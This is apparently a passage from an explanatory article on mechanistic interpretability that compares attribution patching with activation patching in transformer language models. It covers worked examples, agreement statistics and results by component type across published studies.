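# How well attribution patching agrees with activation patching

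## The exact measurement and its gradient estimate

Activation patching is a technique from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains what a model does through its internal computations. It finds which internal parts of a neural network matter for a given behaviour. A researcher runs the network on two inputs that differ in one key detail, copies the activation of a single part (the numbers it outputs) from one run into the other, and measures how much the network's answer changes. This is slow because each part needs a separate run. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed a much faster substitute, attribution patching (AtP), which uses a gradient to estimate the effect of every part at once. Anyone who relies on AtP needs to know how often its estimates agree with the effects measured by activation patching.

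The networks studied here are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, at each token position. Every layer adds its output to this vector. Attention heads move information from one position to another. Multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) process each position separately, and an MLP neuron is a single unit in an MLP. At the last position, the model computes a logit, or raw score, for every possible next token, then converts the logits into probabilities. A component is any internal part whose activation a researcher can replace, from one neuron up to a whole layer's output. Many studies count the same head or neuron at two token positions as two components.

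### Patching one pair of prompts

A standard test case is indirect object identification (IOI). Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used it to trace a group of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. In Nanda's version the clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", and the right continuation is "Mary". The corrupted prompt changes the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right continuation. The output score is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The measurement then takes four steps:

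1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store every activation.
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and note the output score.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation, say that of a single attention head, with its stored clean value. All later layers recompute from there.
4. Subtract the score in step 2 from the score in step 3. The difference is the exact effect of that head.

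Suppose the score is 3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one, and the patched run gives −1. The exact effect is 2, a third of the 6-point difference between the clean and corrupted scores. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) divides the effect by that difference, so that 0 means no change and 1 means full recovery of the clean score.

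Exhaustive patching repeats steps 3 and 4 for every component to map their effects. Nanda patched the residual stream at each layer and position. In the early layers, the large effects were at the second "John", the only word that differs between the two prompts. Around layers 7 and 8, they moved to the final position, following the path of the information about the repeated name.

### The gradient in place of the rerun

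Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write both quantities compactly. Let a be the component's activation in the run that receives the patch, and let δ be the difference between its activation in the other run and a. Let M be the output score as a function of that one activation, with the rest of the input and the computation unchanged. Then:

exact effect: Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

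attribution patching estimate: Δ̂ = ∇M(a) · δ

The gradient ∇M(a) gives, for each number in the activation, the rate at which the score changes as that number changes. The estimate multiplies each rate by the amount the patch would change the corresponding number, then adds up the products. This sum is the first-order term of a Taylor expansion. It equals the exact effect if the score changes linearly from one activation to the other, but curvature in the score can make it differ.

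The formula needs three passes through the network. Two forward passes, one on each prompt, give both activations of every component. One backward pass then gives the slopes, because backpropagation, the procedure that trains neural networks, computes the derivative of a single score with respect to every intermediate activation in order to find the derivatives for the parameters. Training needs only the parameter derivatives, but here the researcher keeps those for the activations. All the slopes describe the same unpatched run, so each component's estimate takes only a subtraction, a multiplication and a sum, with no separate run. Exhaustive patching cannot share work in this way because each patched run departs from the original at a different place.

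Because the estimate is linear, the estimate for an attention layer is exactly the sum of the estimates for its heads. Exact effects need not add up, because components can interact, and a sum of first-order estimates leaves those interactions out. When Zhang and Nanda patched several adjacent MLP layers together, they typically found a peak effect at least 20% larger than the sum of the single-layer effects.

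### What exhaustive patching costs

Exhaustive patching needs one forward pass per component for each prompt pair. Nanda gives the example of GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1,200 attention heads. On a 100-token prompt, patching each head at each position takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass. A backward pass uses about as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to about four forward passes, or roughly 30,000 times less compute. Patching each neuron at each position would take about 31 million forward passes.

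The full sweep is impractical for larger models. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron nodes in DeepMind's language model Chinchilla 70B on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, or about 2.6 million per position. At one forward pass per second, the sweep would take 85 years for a single prompt pair, and averaging over many pairs would take proportionally longer.

Nanda concedes that the comparison is a little unfair to activation patching. A sensible researcher would first patch each head at all positions together, then patch positions separately only for the heads that matter. In GPT-2 small, the first step takes only 144 short runs, one per head, so an approximation is unnecessary. The estimate is useful for fine-grained components, long prompts and large models, where it is also hardest to check against exhaustive patching.

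The usual compromise is to rank all components by the estimate, then measure the exact effects of the highest ranked. An overestimate wastes one forward pass, but an underestimate can permanently exclude an important component.

### A case where the estimate fails

A simple example shows how large an underestimate can be. Suppose the output score is a sigmoid of a single activation x, 1/(1 + e^−x), which rises from 0 to 1 and is nearly flat at both ends. The activation is 6 on the clean prompt and −1 on the corrupted prompt, so the scores are 0.998 and 0.269.

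| Patch | Exact effect | Slope at the start | Distance moved | Estimate | Size of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted value into clean run (6 to −1) | −0.729 | 0.0025 | −7 | −0.017 | 42 times too small |
| Clean value into corrupted run (−1 to 6) | +0.729 | 0.197 | +7 | +1.376 | 1.9 times too large |

At 6 the curve is almost flat, which researchers call saturation, so multiplying the slope by any reasonable distance gives an estimate of almost zero. At the other end the slope is steep, so the straight line overshoots and gives an estimate of 1.376, which is more than the sigmoid's entire range.

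The curve in this example also occurs in attention heads. A head divides its attention among tokens using the softmax function, which, as Kramár and colleagues point out, becomes a sigmoid when only one of its inputs varies. A head that puts nearly all its weight on one name in the clean run and about a quarter of it there in the corrupted run follows exactly this curve. The estimate is much more accurate for smaller changes in the middle of the curve. If an attention weight goes from 0.3 to 0.7, the exact change is 0.4 and the estimate is 0.356, an error of 11%. Nanda expected the method to work best for gradual changes like this one, and found in tests on GPT-2 small that it did well for head outputs and badly for the whole residual stream.

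### Noising and denoising

The four steps for the IOI pair copied clean activations into the corrupted run, which is called denoising. Noising copies corrupted activations into the clean run and measures how much of the behaviour breaks. Attribution patching can estimate either one, always using the gradient from the run that receives the patch. Nanda's post mainly describes denoising and takes the gradient on the corrupted prompt, while Kramár and colleagues use noising and take it on the clean prompt.

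In the sigmoid example, the exact effect had the same size in both directions and only the estimate changed. With several components in play, the exact effect can change too. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains this with logic gates. In an AND gate, the model answers correctly only when components A and B both carry the clean signal. Denoising A alone doesn't restore the answer, because B is still corrupted, but noising A alone breaks it. In an OR gate, either component is enough, so denoising A restores the answer and noising A has no effect, because B still carries the clean signal. Denoising therefore tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary. Comparing an estimate with an exact effect makes sense only if both are computed in the same direction.

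### The recurring tasks

Besides IOI, three other tasks are common. In the greater-than task, from *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023), the model continues "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should prefer two-digit endings above 32. In factual completion, the model recalls a fact, such as "Paris" after "The Eiffel Tower is in", and "The Colosseum is in" is a natural corrupted prompt. Subject-verb agreement requires a verb that matches its subject in number ("the keys are", "the key is"). Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) studied it in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* using causal mediation analysis, the family of statistical methods that includes activation patching.

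Studies that name the same task may corrupt the prompt or score the output differently, and their results may differ for these reasons alone. Hanna and colleagues corrupt the greater-than prompt by replacing the last two digits of the start year with "01", and score the total probability of valid endings minus that of invalid ones. Zhang and Wang put a random token at a fixed position instead, and score the log probability of the correct next token. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) uses IOI, factual completion and subject-verb agreement, all with a logit difference.

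### What the exact effect is exact about

The exact effect is the result of one particular intervention, and it depends on the prompt pair, the output score and the direction of patching. An estimate that matches it perfectly may still provide little information about a component's "true importance".

The choice of prompt pair matters a good deal. Wang and colleagues identified three "name mover" heads that copy the answer to the output in IOI. Zhang and Nanda missed most of them when they corrupted the second mention of the subject, but almost every variant of activation patching found all three when they corrupted the two names at the start of the sentence. The kind of corruption also matters. Some researchers add random noise to the subject's tokens instead of swapping in another subject. In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), noise cut the probability of "Seattle"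 as the Space Needle's city from 0.923 to 0.001. Zhang and Nanda found that peak effects in GPT-2 XL's MLP layers were two to five times higher with noise than with swapping.

The choice of output score can cause patching to miss a component. GPT-2 small has a head in layer 11 that makes the correct name less likely. In Zhang and Nanda's corrupted IOI runs, the correct name had an average probability of only 0.03, and since a probability cannot fall below zero, no head could show an effect lower than −0.03. Their threshold for detecting a harmful head was about −0.027. This head's effect was −0.022, so it went undetected, but they did detect it using the logit difference, which has no such floor. The choice of score may also bias the comparison between attribution patching and activation patching. Kramár and colleagues report results for the log probability, and remark that a logit difference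 might favour attribution patching because it is linear in the final logits.

Even a well-chosen experiment can understate a component's importance. Wang and colleagues found that when a researcher disables the name movers, backup heads take over their function, so the name movers look less important than they normally are. Averaging over many prompts also understates the importance of a component that responds to one particular name. Kramár and colleagues saw a few such cases, where a real effect on one prompt nearly vanished in the mean.

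### Scores that project onto the answer

Direct logit attribution, another score that takes little compute, is easy to confuse with attribution patching. It projects a component's output onto the direction in the residual stream that raises the answer's logit. It needs no gradient through the later layers because it covers only the direct path from the component to the output. As Kramár and colleagues note, a component at any position before the last has no direct effect, however heavily later layers depend on it.

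Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, applied this idea to reward models, networks that developers use to rate text for human preference when training chatbots. A reward model ends in one weight vector, and Nadaf's "component attribution" projects the output of each attention and MLP layer onto it. The resulting ranking did not match the ranking from activation patching. The mean rank correlation (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation) was −0.256 in one model and −0.027 in the other. These results come from a single preference pair for each of three quality dimensions.

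Nadaf tested direct projection rather than attribution patching, so the paper's correlations and its conclusion that "linear attribution does not predict causal importance" are not evidence about how well the gradient estimate agrees with activation patching. For an MLP in the first of 32 layers, attribution patching uses a gradient that runs through all 31 later layers, while direct projection omits those layers. The mismatch Nadaf found is consistent with this omission: on one helpfulness example, projection ranked the last three MLPs highest, while activation patching ranked the first two highest.

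## What counts as agreement

A study that runs both methods on the same components gets an exact effect from activation patching and an estimate from attribution patching for each one. Researchers usually summarize the comparison with one or two statistics, but they choose different ones. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation. Kramár and colleagues count the forward passes needed to find the largest effects, and Zhang and colleagues mainly average the size of the errors. Estimates can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Which measure matters depends on whether the researcher wants a shortlist, a complete ranking or accurate effect sizes.

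### Ten components and two estimates

Suppose a model has ten components, two of which have large effects. Estimate A gets those two effects right but ranks the other eight components in reverse order. Estimate B is exact except that it assigns zero to one of the two large effects, which can happen when an attention head saturates.

| Component | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
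| Exact effect | 10 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Estimate A | 10 | 8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Estimate B | 10 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

For finding the important components, A is perfect and B is poor. The usual statistics do not all reflect this:

| Statistic | Estimate A | Estimate B |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.99 | 0.73 |
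| R squared | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Slope (estimate against exact effect) | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| Spearman rank correlation | −0.02 | 0.56 |
| Kendall rank correlation | −0.24 | 0.64 |
| Top-2 overlap | 100% | 50% |
| Top-5 overlap | 40% | 80% |
| Mean absolute error | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| Top-5 relative error | 3% | 16% |
| Exact measurements needed to find the two largest effects | 2 | 10 |

### Pearson correlation, R squared and slope

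The Pearson correlation measures how closely the points lie to a straight line when each component's estimate is plotted against its exact effect:

r = Σ(Δᵢ − mean Δ)(Δ̂ᵢ − mean Δ̂) / √[Σ(Δᵢ − mean Δ)² · Σ(Δ̂ᵢ − mean Δ̂)²]

Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1. Because the formula multiplies distances from the mean, a few large effects can determine the result. Without components 1 and 2, A's correlation drops from 0.99 to −1.

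The correlation also ignores scale. If every estimate were half the exact effect, r would still be 1, but the slope of the best-fitting line would be 0.5. For a straight-line fit, R squared is the square of r and gives the share of the variation in one list that the line accounts for.

A slope is hard to interpret when R squared is low. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared the two methods on edges, the connections that carry one component's output into a later component. In a small model that completes Python docstrings, they found an R squared of 0.27 and a slope of 0.531, and concluded that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are. But the slope depends on which method's scores go on which axis, and the two possible slopes always multiply to R squared. Swapping the axes gives a slope of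 0.27 / 0.531, or 0.51, which by the same reasoning would mean that attribution patching makes effects look about half as large as they are. The two sets of scores had almost the same spread, and both slopes are near one half because the points scatter widely, which flattens the fitted line whichever way the axes are assigned.

Syed and colleagues had better evidence of overestimation for a few outlying edges. They moved each edge's activation gradually from its clean to its corrupted value and recorded the output score along the way. The curve bent downwards, so a straight line with the same starting slope overshot the end point.

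### Rank correlations

The Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the values' ranks. Without ties it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a component's two ranks and n is the number of components. The Kendall correlation is the share of component pairs that the estimate puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. Estimate A orders 17 of the 45 pairs correctly, and B orders 37.

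Both statistics treat all ranks alike, so swapping components 9 and 10 lowers the score as much as swapping components 1 and 2. This is why A, which reverses eight negligible components, scores so much worse than B. Something similar happens in real models, where most components have small effects. For the attention heads of Llama-3.1-70B, *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.983 and a Spearman correlation of only 0.60, yet the two methods shared 95% of their top 20 heads. The paper accepts the estimate for selecting heads but warns that the complete rankings are not interchangeable.

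Zhang and Wang report Kendall's correlation and a statistic from search-engine research, normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). NDCG gives each relevant component more credit the higher it appears in the estimated list, then divides the total by the score of a perfect ordering. This makes it better than a rank correlation for judging a shortlist.

### Overlap and the two miss rates

Top-k overlap is the share of the k components with the largest exact effects that are also among the k components with the largest estimates. It does not measure the order within the top k or anything below it, so the choice of k matters a great deal. In the example, A has the higher overlap at k = 2, but B has the higher overlap at k = 5.

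A miss is a component with a large exact effect that the estimate ranks too low for the shortlist. Researchers can define "large" by the effect's rank or by its size, which gives two miss rates.

Agreement at a cut-off rank k can be measured by comparing the k components with the largest exact effects to a shortlist of the m components with the largest estimates. If h components appear in both lists, the miss rate is (k − h)/k. When the lists are equally long, the top-k overlap is h/k, so the miss rate is one minus the overlap, and the shortlist contains one false alarm (a component that doesn't belong in the top k) for each component it misses. Lengthening the shortlist can lower the miss rate or leave it unchanged, but can't raise it. B misses half of the top two with a shortlist of two, and still misses half with a shortlist of nine.

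Among components whose exact effect is at least a threshold θ in absolute size, the miss rate is the share that the shortlist leaves out. With θ = 5 and a shortlist of two, A misses none and B misses one of two.

The rank version always treats k components as important, even if only two are. At k = 5, A's miss rate is 60% and B's is 20%, although the three components A misses have effects of 0.8 or less and the one B misses has an effect of 8. The threshold version avoids this, but its threshold must suit the output score in use, since a value in logits does not carry over to probabilities. The number of components above the threshold also changes from prompt to prompt. Kramár and colleagues use a threshold θ when they test whether any component outside the shortlist could still have an effect of θ or more.

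Whether an attention head counts as a miss can depend on k. On IOI, Zhang and Wang found that one head in GPT-2 small ranked 7th by exact effect and 27th by estimate. If the list of important heads and the shortlist each have k entries, this head is a miss for every k from 7 to 26. Below 7 it doesn't count as important, and from 27 on the shortlist includes it.

### Recall at a given cost

Recall is the share of the important components that a procedure finds, or one minus the miss rate. It is more informative when the study also reports how much computation was needed to reach it. Kramár and colleagues measure components exactly, in order of estimated effect, until they have covered all K components with the largest exact effects. The total number of forward passes, including those for the estimates, is the "cost of verified recall". They also report the number of passes needed to reach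 90% of the top K, which shows whether a few badly ranked components account for most of the computation.

In the ten-component example, finding the top two takes two exact measurements with A. With B it takes all ten, the same as exhaustive patching, because component 2 is last on the list. In a large model, ranking a single important component far too low can add thousands of measurements.

To compare methods across many values of K, Kramár and colleagues average the compute each method needs on a logarithmic scale, with weight 1/K so that short and long lists count about equally. They then divide by the compute needed to check components in the true order, so the ideal ratio is 1. They did not assess how well the estimated effect sizes match the exact ones, so their results support claims about finding components but not about measuring their effects.

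### Error in the effect sizes

Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance between the estimate and the exact effect, in the units of the output score. It is the right statistic when the estimates will be used as measurements, but it can mislead when they are used to choose a shortlist. In the example, estimates equal to half the exact effects would have an MAE of 1.08, worse than A or B, but would still rank every component correctly. Adding the same amount to every estimate would also raise the MAE without changing their order. Zhang and colleagues found that a lower MAE does not necessarily improve recall of the ten largest effects.

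Dividing errors by the size of the effects makes them comparable across models, but studies do this differently. Zhang and Wang's main measure, top-5 relative error, is the MAE on the five components with the largest exact effects, divided by the range of exact effects. Zhang and colleagues divide the sum of all components' absolute errors by the sum of the absolute effects. In their broader comparisons, Zhang and Wang calculate a relative error for each component and report the median.

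| Version of relative error | Estimate A | Estimate B |
|---|---|---|
| Top-5 error over the range of effects | 3% | 16% |
| Summed error over summed effects | 15% | 37% |
| Median of each component's own relative error | 61% | 0% |

B's median error is zero because nine of its ten estimates are exact. The median describes the typical component well but does not reflect the one that B gets badly wrong.

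### Signs and averaging

An effect can be positive or negative, since some components make the right answer less likely. Suppose the exact effect of component 2 were −8 but its estimate were +8, and all the other estimates were exact. The Pearson correlation would be 0.19 for the signed values and 1 for the absolute values. A sign error does no harm to a shortlist ranked by absolute size, because measuring the shortlisted components exactly will give the right sign, but it would mislead anyone who used the estimate directly. Studies also differ in how they treat sign. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* ranks heads from the most positive estimate down, which puts strongly harmful heads last, while Kramár and colleagues rank by absolute size.

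When effects are averaged over prompts, absolute values can be taken before or after averaging. If a component's effect is +3 on one prompt and −3 on another, taking them before gives 3 and taking them after gives 0. Kramár and colleagues take them after averaging for the exact effect, but before averaging for the estimate. An estimate that was perfect on both prompts would therefore give this component a 3 when its exact effect is recorded as 0, and checking it would waste a measurement.

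Kramár and colleagues accept this to avoid misses. Suppose a component's exact effects are +5 and −3, which average to 1, and the estimates are +4 and −4. Each estimate is off by only 1, but their average is 0, so the component would drop to the bottom of the list. Averaging the estimates' absolute values gives 4 and keeps it near the top. To see how often this matters, they define a component's cancellation ratio as 1 − |sum of effects| / (sum of |effects|). The ratio is 0 when all effects have the same sign and 1 when they cancel completely. For +5 and −3 it is 0.75. They report frequent cancellation across IOI prompts but do not test how many misses averaging absolute values prevents.

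Other studies average attribution patching estimates and activation patching effects in the same way. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues take the signed average of each over prompts, and Zhang and Wang rank heads by the average absolute value of each. Averaging can hide errors, because an estimate that is too high by 1 on one prompt and too low by 1 on the next has an average error of zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore report the error on individual prompts separately from the error in the average effect.

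Pooling different kinds of prompts can also obscure how well the two methods agree. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares signed effects in models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In one of these models, π0.5, swapping directions such as "left" and "right" produced clearly negative exact effects in several layers where the estimates were close to zero or slightly positive. Leaving out these prompts raised the Spearman correlation from 0.10 to 0.25, but the Pearson correlation only from 0.09 to 0.10.

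### Components with almost no effect

Most statistics that cover all components depend on how many unimportant ones the study includes. If the example had 90 more components, all with positive effects below 0.001, and B estimated each of them exactly, B's Spearman correlation would rise from 0.56 to 0.94 and its MAE would fall from 0.80 to 0.08, but it would still miss the second most important component. An estimate that got the two large effects right and put the other 98 components in random order would have a top-2 overlap of 100%, but its Spearman correlation would average about 0.06.

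Removing the unimportant components also removes false alarms, which are components with a large estimated effect but no real one. Zhang and Wang tested sparse features, which are directions in a model's activations that a separate network has learned to pick out. They kept only features with an exact effect above 0.00000001 in absolute size, which left about 2,500 per layer. Their sample therefore contains fewer false alarms than a researcher would find in practice.

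Zhang and Wang tested 256 MLP neurons per layer, out of 4,096 in each layer of Pythia-410M. If they sampled at random, each neuron had a 1 in 16 chance of being tested. A sample this size is enough to measure a typical error, but it will leave out most of the neurons with the largest effects, so it cannot show how often attribution patching misses them.

### What a study needs to report

A study's agreement figure is usable only if the study states the type and number of components it compared, any sampling or filtering, the output score, the direction of patching, and how it handled signs and averaging in each list. The number of components also determines the top-k overlap expected by chance, which is k divided by that number. Estimate A's top-5 overlap of 40% is below the 50% that a random ordering of ten components would average. For the top 20 of the 5,120 heads in Llama-3.1-70B, the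 overlap expected by chance is 0.4%.

If the estimates are used to shortlist components, the study should report the miss rate, the length of the shortlist, and the exact effects of the missed components. In a shortlist of 20, including the 21st component instead of the 20th is harmless if their effects are nearly equal. Kramár and colleagues plot the distribution of exact effects for each model and set of prompts, which makes it easier to judge how much a miss matters. If readers will use the estimates as measurements, they also need the error in the units of the score.

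Studies often omit the uncertainty across prompts when they report rankings. Zhang and Wang resampled their prompts 1,000 times to get confidence intervals for the errors, but they give the IOI and greater-than ranking results as single values. Among 20 heads, overlaps of 95% and 100% differ by one head, and a different set of prompts might reverse that difference. A study is most useful when it publishes the exact effect and the estimate for every component on every prompt, because readers can then calculate whichever statistic they need.

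## Comparisons by type of component

How well attribution patching agrees with activation patching depends heavily on which part of the model is patched. Later measurements support only part of a common rule of thumb that goes back to Nanda's first tests. The rule is that attribution patching works for small components, such as the output of one attention head, and fails for large ones, such as the whole residual stream.

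### The first tests, on GPT-2 small

Nanda ran both methods on IOI in GPT-2 small and compared them in scatter plots. The methods agreed well on the outputs of single heads. They also agreed on each head's attention pattern and on its queries, keys and values, the vectors that determine where the head attends and what it copies. Splitting the heads' effects by token position gave much the same result. For whole layers, the methods agreed well on the outputs of every attention layer and of every MLP layer except the first. They agreed badly on the first MLP layer and the residual stream, although the residual-stream estimates still showed roughly where the important information was.

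Nanda explains the weaker agreement for the residual stream mainly by layer normalisation (LayerNorm), which rescales the stream to a standard size before each layer uses it. After rescaling, lengthening the stream without changing its direction makes no difference, so the gradient-based estimate leaves out any part of a patch that points along the existing stream. It leaves out little of one head's output, which is usually a small part of the stream and nearly at right angles to the rest, but it can leave out much more of a patch that replaces the whole stream.

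Suppose the stream holds two numbers. The first is 1 and represents content that both prompts share. The second represents the name and is −1 in the corrupted run and +1 in the clean run. The output score is the second number divided by the stream's length, √2. Patching the clean stream into the corrupted run moves the score from −0.71 to 0.71, so the exact effect is 1.41. Attribution patching multiplies the slope at the corrupted value, 0.35, by the distance to the clean value, 2, which gives an estimate of 0.71, half the exact effect. If the shared content were 3 instead of 1, the name would make up less of the stream and the estimate would be only 10% too small. Nanda suggested treating the length as a constant when computing the gradient, which would make the estimate exact here because the stream has the same length in both runs.

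Large patches also change several things at once, and a first-order estimate leaves out the interactions between them. For example, an attention head multiplies the value at a position by the attention weight it gives that position, and both depend on the residual stream there. If a patch raises the weight from 0.2 to 0.8 and the value from 1 to 3, the product rises by 2.2, from 0.2 to 2.4. The first-order estimate of this change is only 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.0.

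The first MLP layer needs a different explanation. In GPT-2 small it works largely as an extended embedding, and later layers use its output where they might otherwise use the token's embedding. There are only about 50,000 possible tokens, so Nanda doubted that a straight line between the values for two of them would be a good approximation.

The two methods' agreement on attention heads did not always extend to backup heads in IOI. When a patch changes a name mover head, backup heads adjust their attention to compensate. These adjustments cancel out over the full step from corrupted to clean, but not partway along it, so the gradient can give a backup head a large estimate when its exact effect is small. Nanda thought this might be useful for finding heads that activation patching would miss.

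### Edges

For edges in the docstring model, Syed and colleagues found an R squared of 0.27 between attribution patching and activation patching, which corresponds to a Pearson correlation of only 0.52. Edges should agree at least as well as heads if only the size of the change matters, because patching a head's output changes what every later component reads from it, while patching an edge changes what only one of them reads. MLP activation functions cannot be the cause of the low correlation, because the model has four attention layers and no MLPs.

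One of the overestimated outliers is the edge on the far right of the scatter plot. Corrupting this edge raised the logit difference slightly, so the edge was mildly harmful on this task. Attribution patching overestimated the rise because the logit difference climbed fastest near the clean activation, where the method takes the gradient.

This edge's estimate was too high, and the edge lies furthest to the right, so the estimates are on the horizontal axis. The slope of 0.531 therefore predicts exact effects from estimates. If two edges' estimates differ by 1, their exact effects differ by about 0.53 on average. That is a reasonable discount to apply to an estimate in this model, even though the low slope comes from scatter rather than consistent overestimation.

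Overestimates like these do little harm in screening, which may help explain why Syed and colleagues recovered known circuits well even though their estimates correlated weakly with the exact effects.

### Layer outputs in eight models

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues quantified Nanda's comparison and extended it to more models. They used 100 pairs of IOI prompts, swapped the two names' roles within each pair, and used the logit difference as the metric. They also tested their own method, relevance patching (RelP), which multiplies the same activation difference by a modified gradient. The table gives each method's Pearson correlation with the exact effects.

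| Model | Attention outputs: AtP | RelP | MLP outputs: AtP | RelP | Residual stream: AtP | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.753 | 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.961 | 0.982 | 0.551 | 0.993 | 0.671 | 0.884 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.461 | 0.965 | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.740 | 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.981 | 0.986 | 0.507 | 0.967 | 0.728 | 0.898 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.879 | 0.903 | 0.501 | 0.948 | 0.695 | 0.874 |
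| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.933 | 0.965 | 0.717 | 0.981 | 0.684 | 0.922 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.395 | 0.569 | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.230 | 0.549 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.391 | 0.769 |

Attribution patching correlated best with activation patching on attention outputs in six of the eight models, as Nanda's tests would suggest. MLP outputs do not fit the size rule. An MLP layer's output has as many numbers as an attention layer's output, and it is only one part of the residual stream. But in all five GPT-2 and Pythia models, the two methods agreed less on MLP outputs than on the whole stream. In GPT-2 Large the correlation for MLP outputs was 0.006, so the estimates had practically no linear relationship with the exact effects.

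The low correlation of 0.195 for GPT-2 Small could still be consistent with Nanda's finding of good agreement for every MLP layer except the first. A single badly estimated component with a large effect can greatly lower a Pearson correlation, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues' plots show poor estimates at the first MLP layer in GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Pythia-410M. Recomputing the correlation without the first layer would show whether that layer explains the low value.

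RelP's results help to locate the source of the error. In the GPT-2 and Pythia models, RelP departs from the ordinary gradient in two ways. It treats LayerNorm's scaling factor as a constant, as Nanda had suggested. It does the same with the factor Φ(x), which rises from 0 to 1, in GELU(x) = xΦ(x), the activation function in these models' MLPs. It does not change how the gradient passes through the attention softmax. These two changes alone raised GPT-2 Large's correlation from 0.006 to 0.956 for MLP outputs and from 0.461 to 0.965 for attention outputs, so much of the disagreement in these models must come from normalisation, activation functions or both. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues always applied the two changes together, so their results do not separate the two.

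Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested the LayerNorm explanation by removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 models. They replaced its varying scaling factor with a fixed number, one LayerNorm at a time, and trained the model briefly after each replacement so that it could adapt. For comparison, they gave copies that kept LayerNorm the same amount of extra training. Removing LayerNorm eliminated the error in direct logit attribution, which had been 49% in the original GPT-2 Small, but did not significantly improve the accuracy of attribution patching.

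This is evidence against LayerNorm as the main cause, but it is not conclusive, because a model retrained to work without normalisation may compute its answers differently. Together with RelP's success, this evidence makes the activation functions a more likely cause of the errors in GPT-2.

### Neurons before and after the activation function

Neurons offer a cleaner test of how the activation function affects attribution patching's accuracy. An MLP neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and then applies the activation function. A researcher can patch the neuron before or after the activation function. In GPT-2 and Pythia, the exact effect is the same either way, because inserting the other run's sum produces the other run's output, but attribution patching's estimate of that effect differs.

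Zhang and Wang report the median relative error of attribution patching for several types of component. Most of these tests used factual prompts in which they replaced one token with a random one.

| Component | GPT-2 Small | Pythia-410M | Pythia-2.8B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 5.1% | 4.1% | – | 5.4% | 7.4% |
| Neurons, after activation function | – | 4.3% | 6.2% | – | – |
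| Neurons, before activation function | 32.8% | 35.2% | 35.4% | – | – |
| Residual stream | 42.1% | 45.4% | – | – | – |
| MLP layer outputs | – | – | – | 45.6% | – |

In both Pythia models, taking the estimate after the activation function instead of before it cut the typical error from about 35% to 4–6%. The component and its exact effect are the same in both cases, so the size of either cannot explain the difference. Most of the error in the estimate taken before the activation function must come from that function, and the rest of the network must be close to linear in a typical neuron's output.

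For example, suppose a neuron's sum is −2 in the run that receives the patch and 1 in the other run. GELU turns these into −0.05 and 0.84, so the neuron's output rises by 0.89. An estimate taken after the activation function uses this actual rise. An estimate taken before it multiplies GELU's slope at −2, which is −0.085, by the difference of 3 between the two sums. This gives a predicted change in output of −0.26, which has the wrong sign. RelP would replace the slope with Φ(−2), about 0.023, and predict a change of 0.07, which has the right sign but is 13 times too small.

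The problem persists even in the last layer, where only the final normalisation and the conversion to logits follow the neuron. Zhang and Wang tested 128 last-layer neurons in Pythia-410M and found that estimates taken before the activation function were off by 33% when the output score was a raw logit and by 41% when it was a log probability.

These figures cast some doubt on Zhang and Wang's broader claim that most of the error comes from the network after the patched component, not from the component's own curvature. Zhang and Wang tried to correct the estimates using only the activation function's curvature, which made the estimates worse. But their formula does not multiply the curvature by how strongly the neuron's output affects the score, so the failed correction does not show that the activation function is unimportant.

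In GPT-2 and Pythia, researchers should estimate neuron effects after the activation function, which requires no extra computation. Qwen and Gemma have gated MLPs, in which a neuron's output is the product of two terms, only one of which passes through the activation function. Patching that term alone is a different intervention from patching the neuron's output, so their exact effects can differ.

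### Sparse features

A sparse autoencoder, a network that learns sparse features, rewrites an activation as a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how active the feature is. An error term holds whatever the features fail to capture. Researchers can patch a feature or the error term like any other component.

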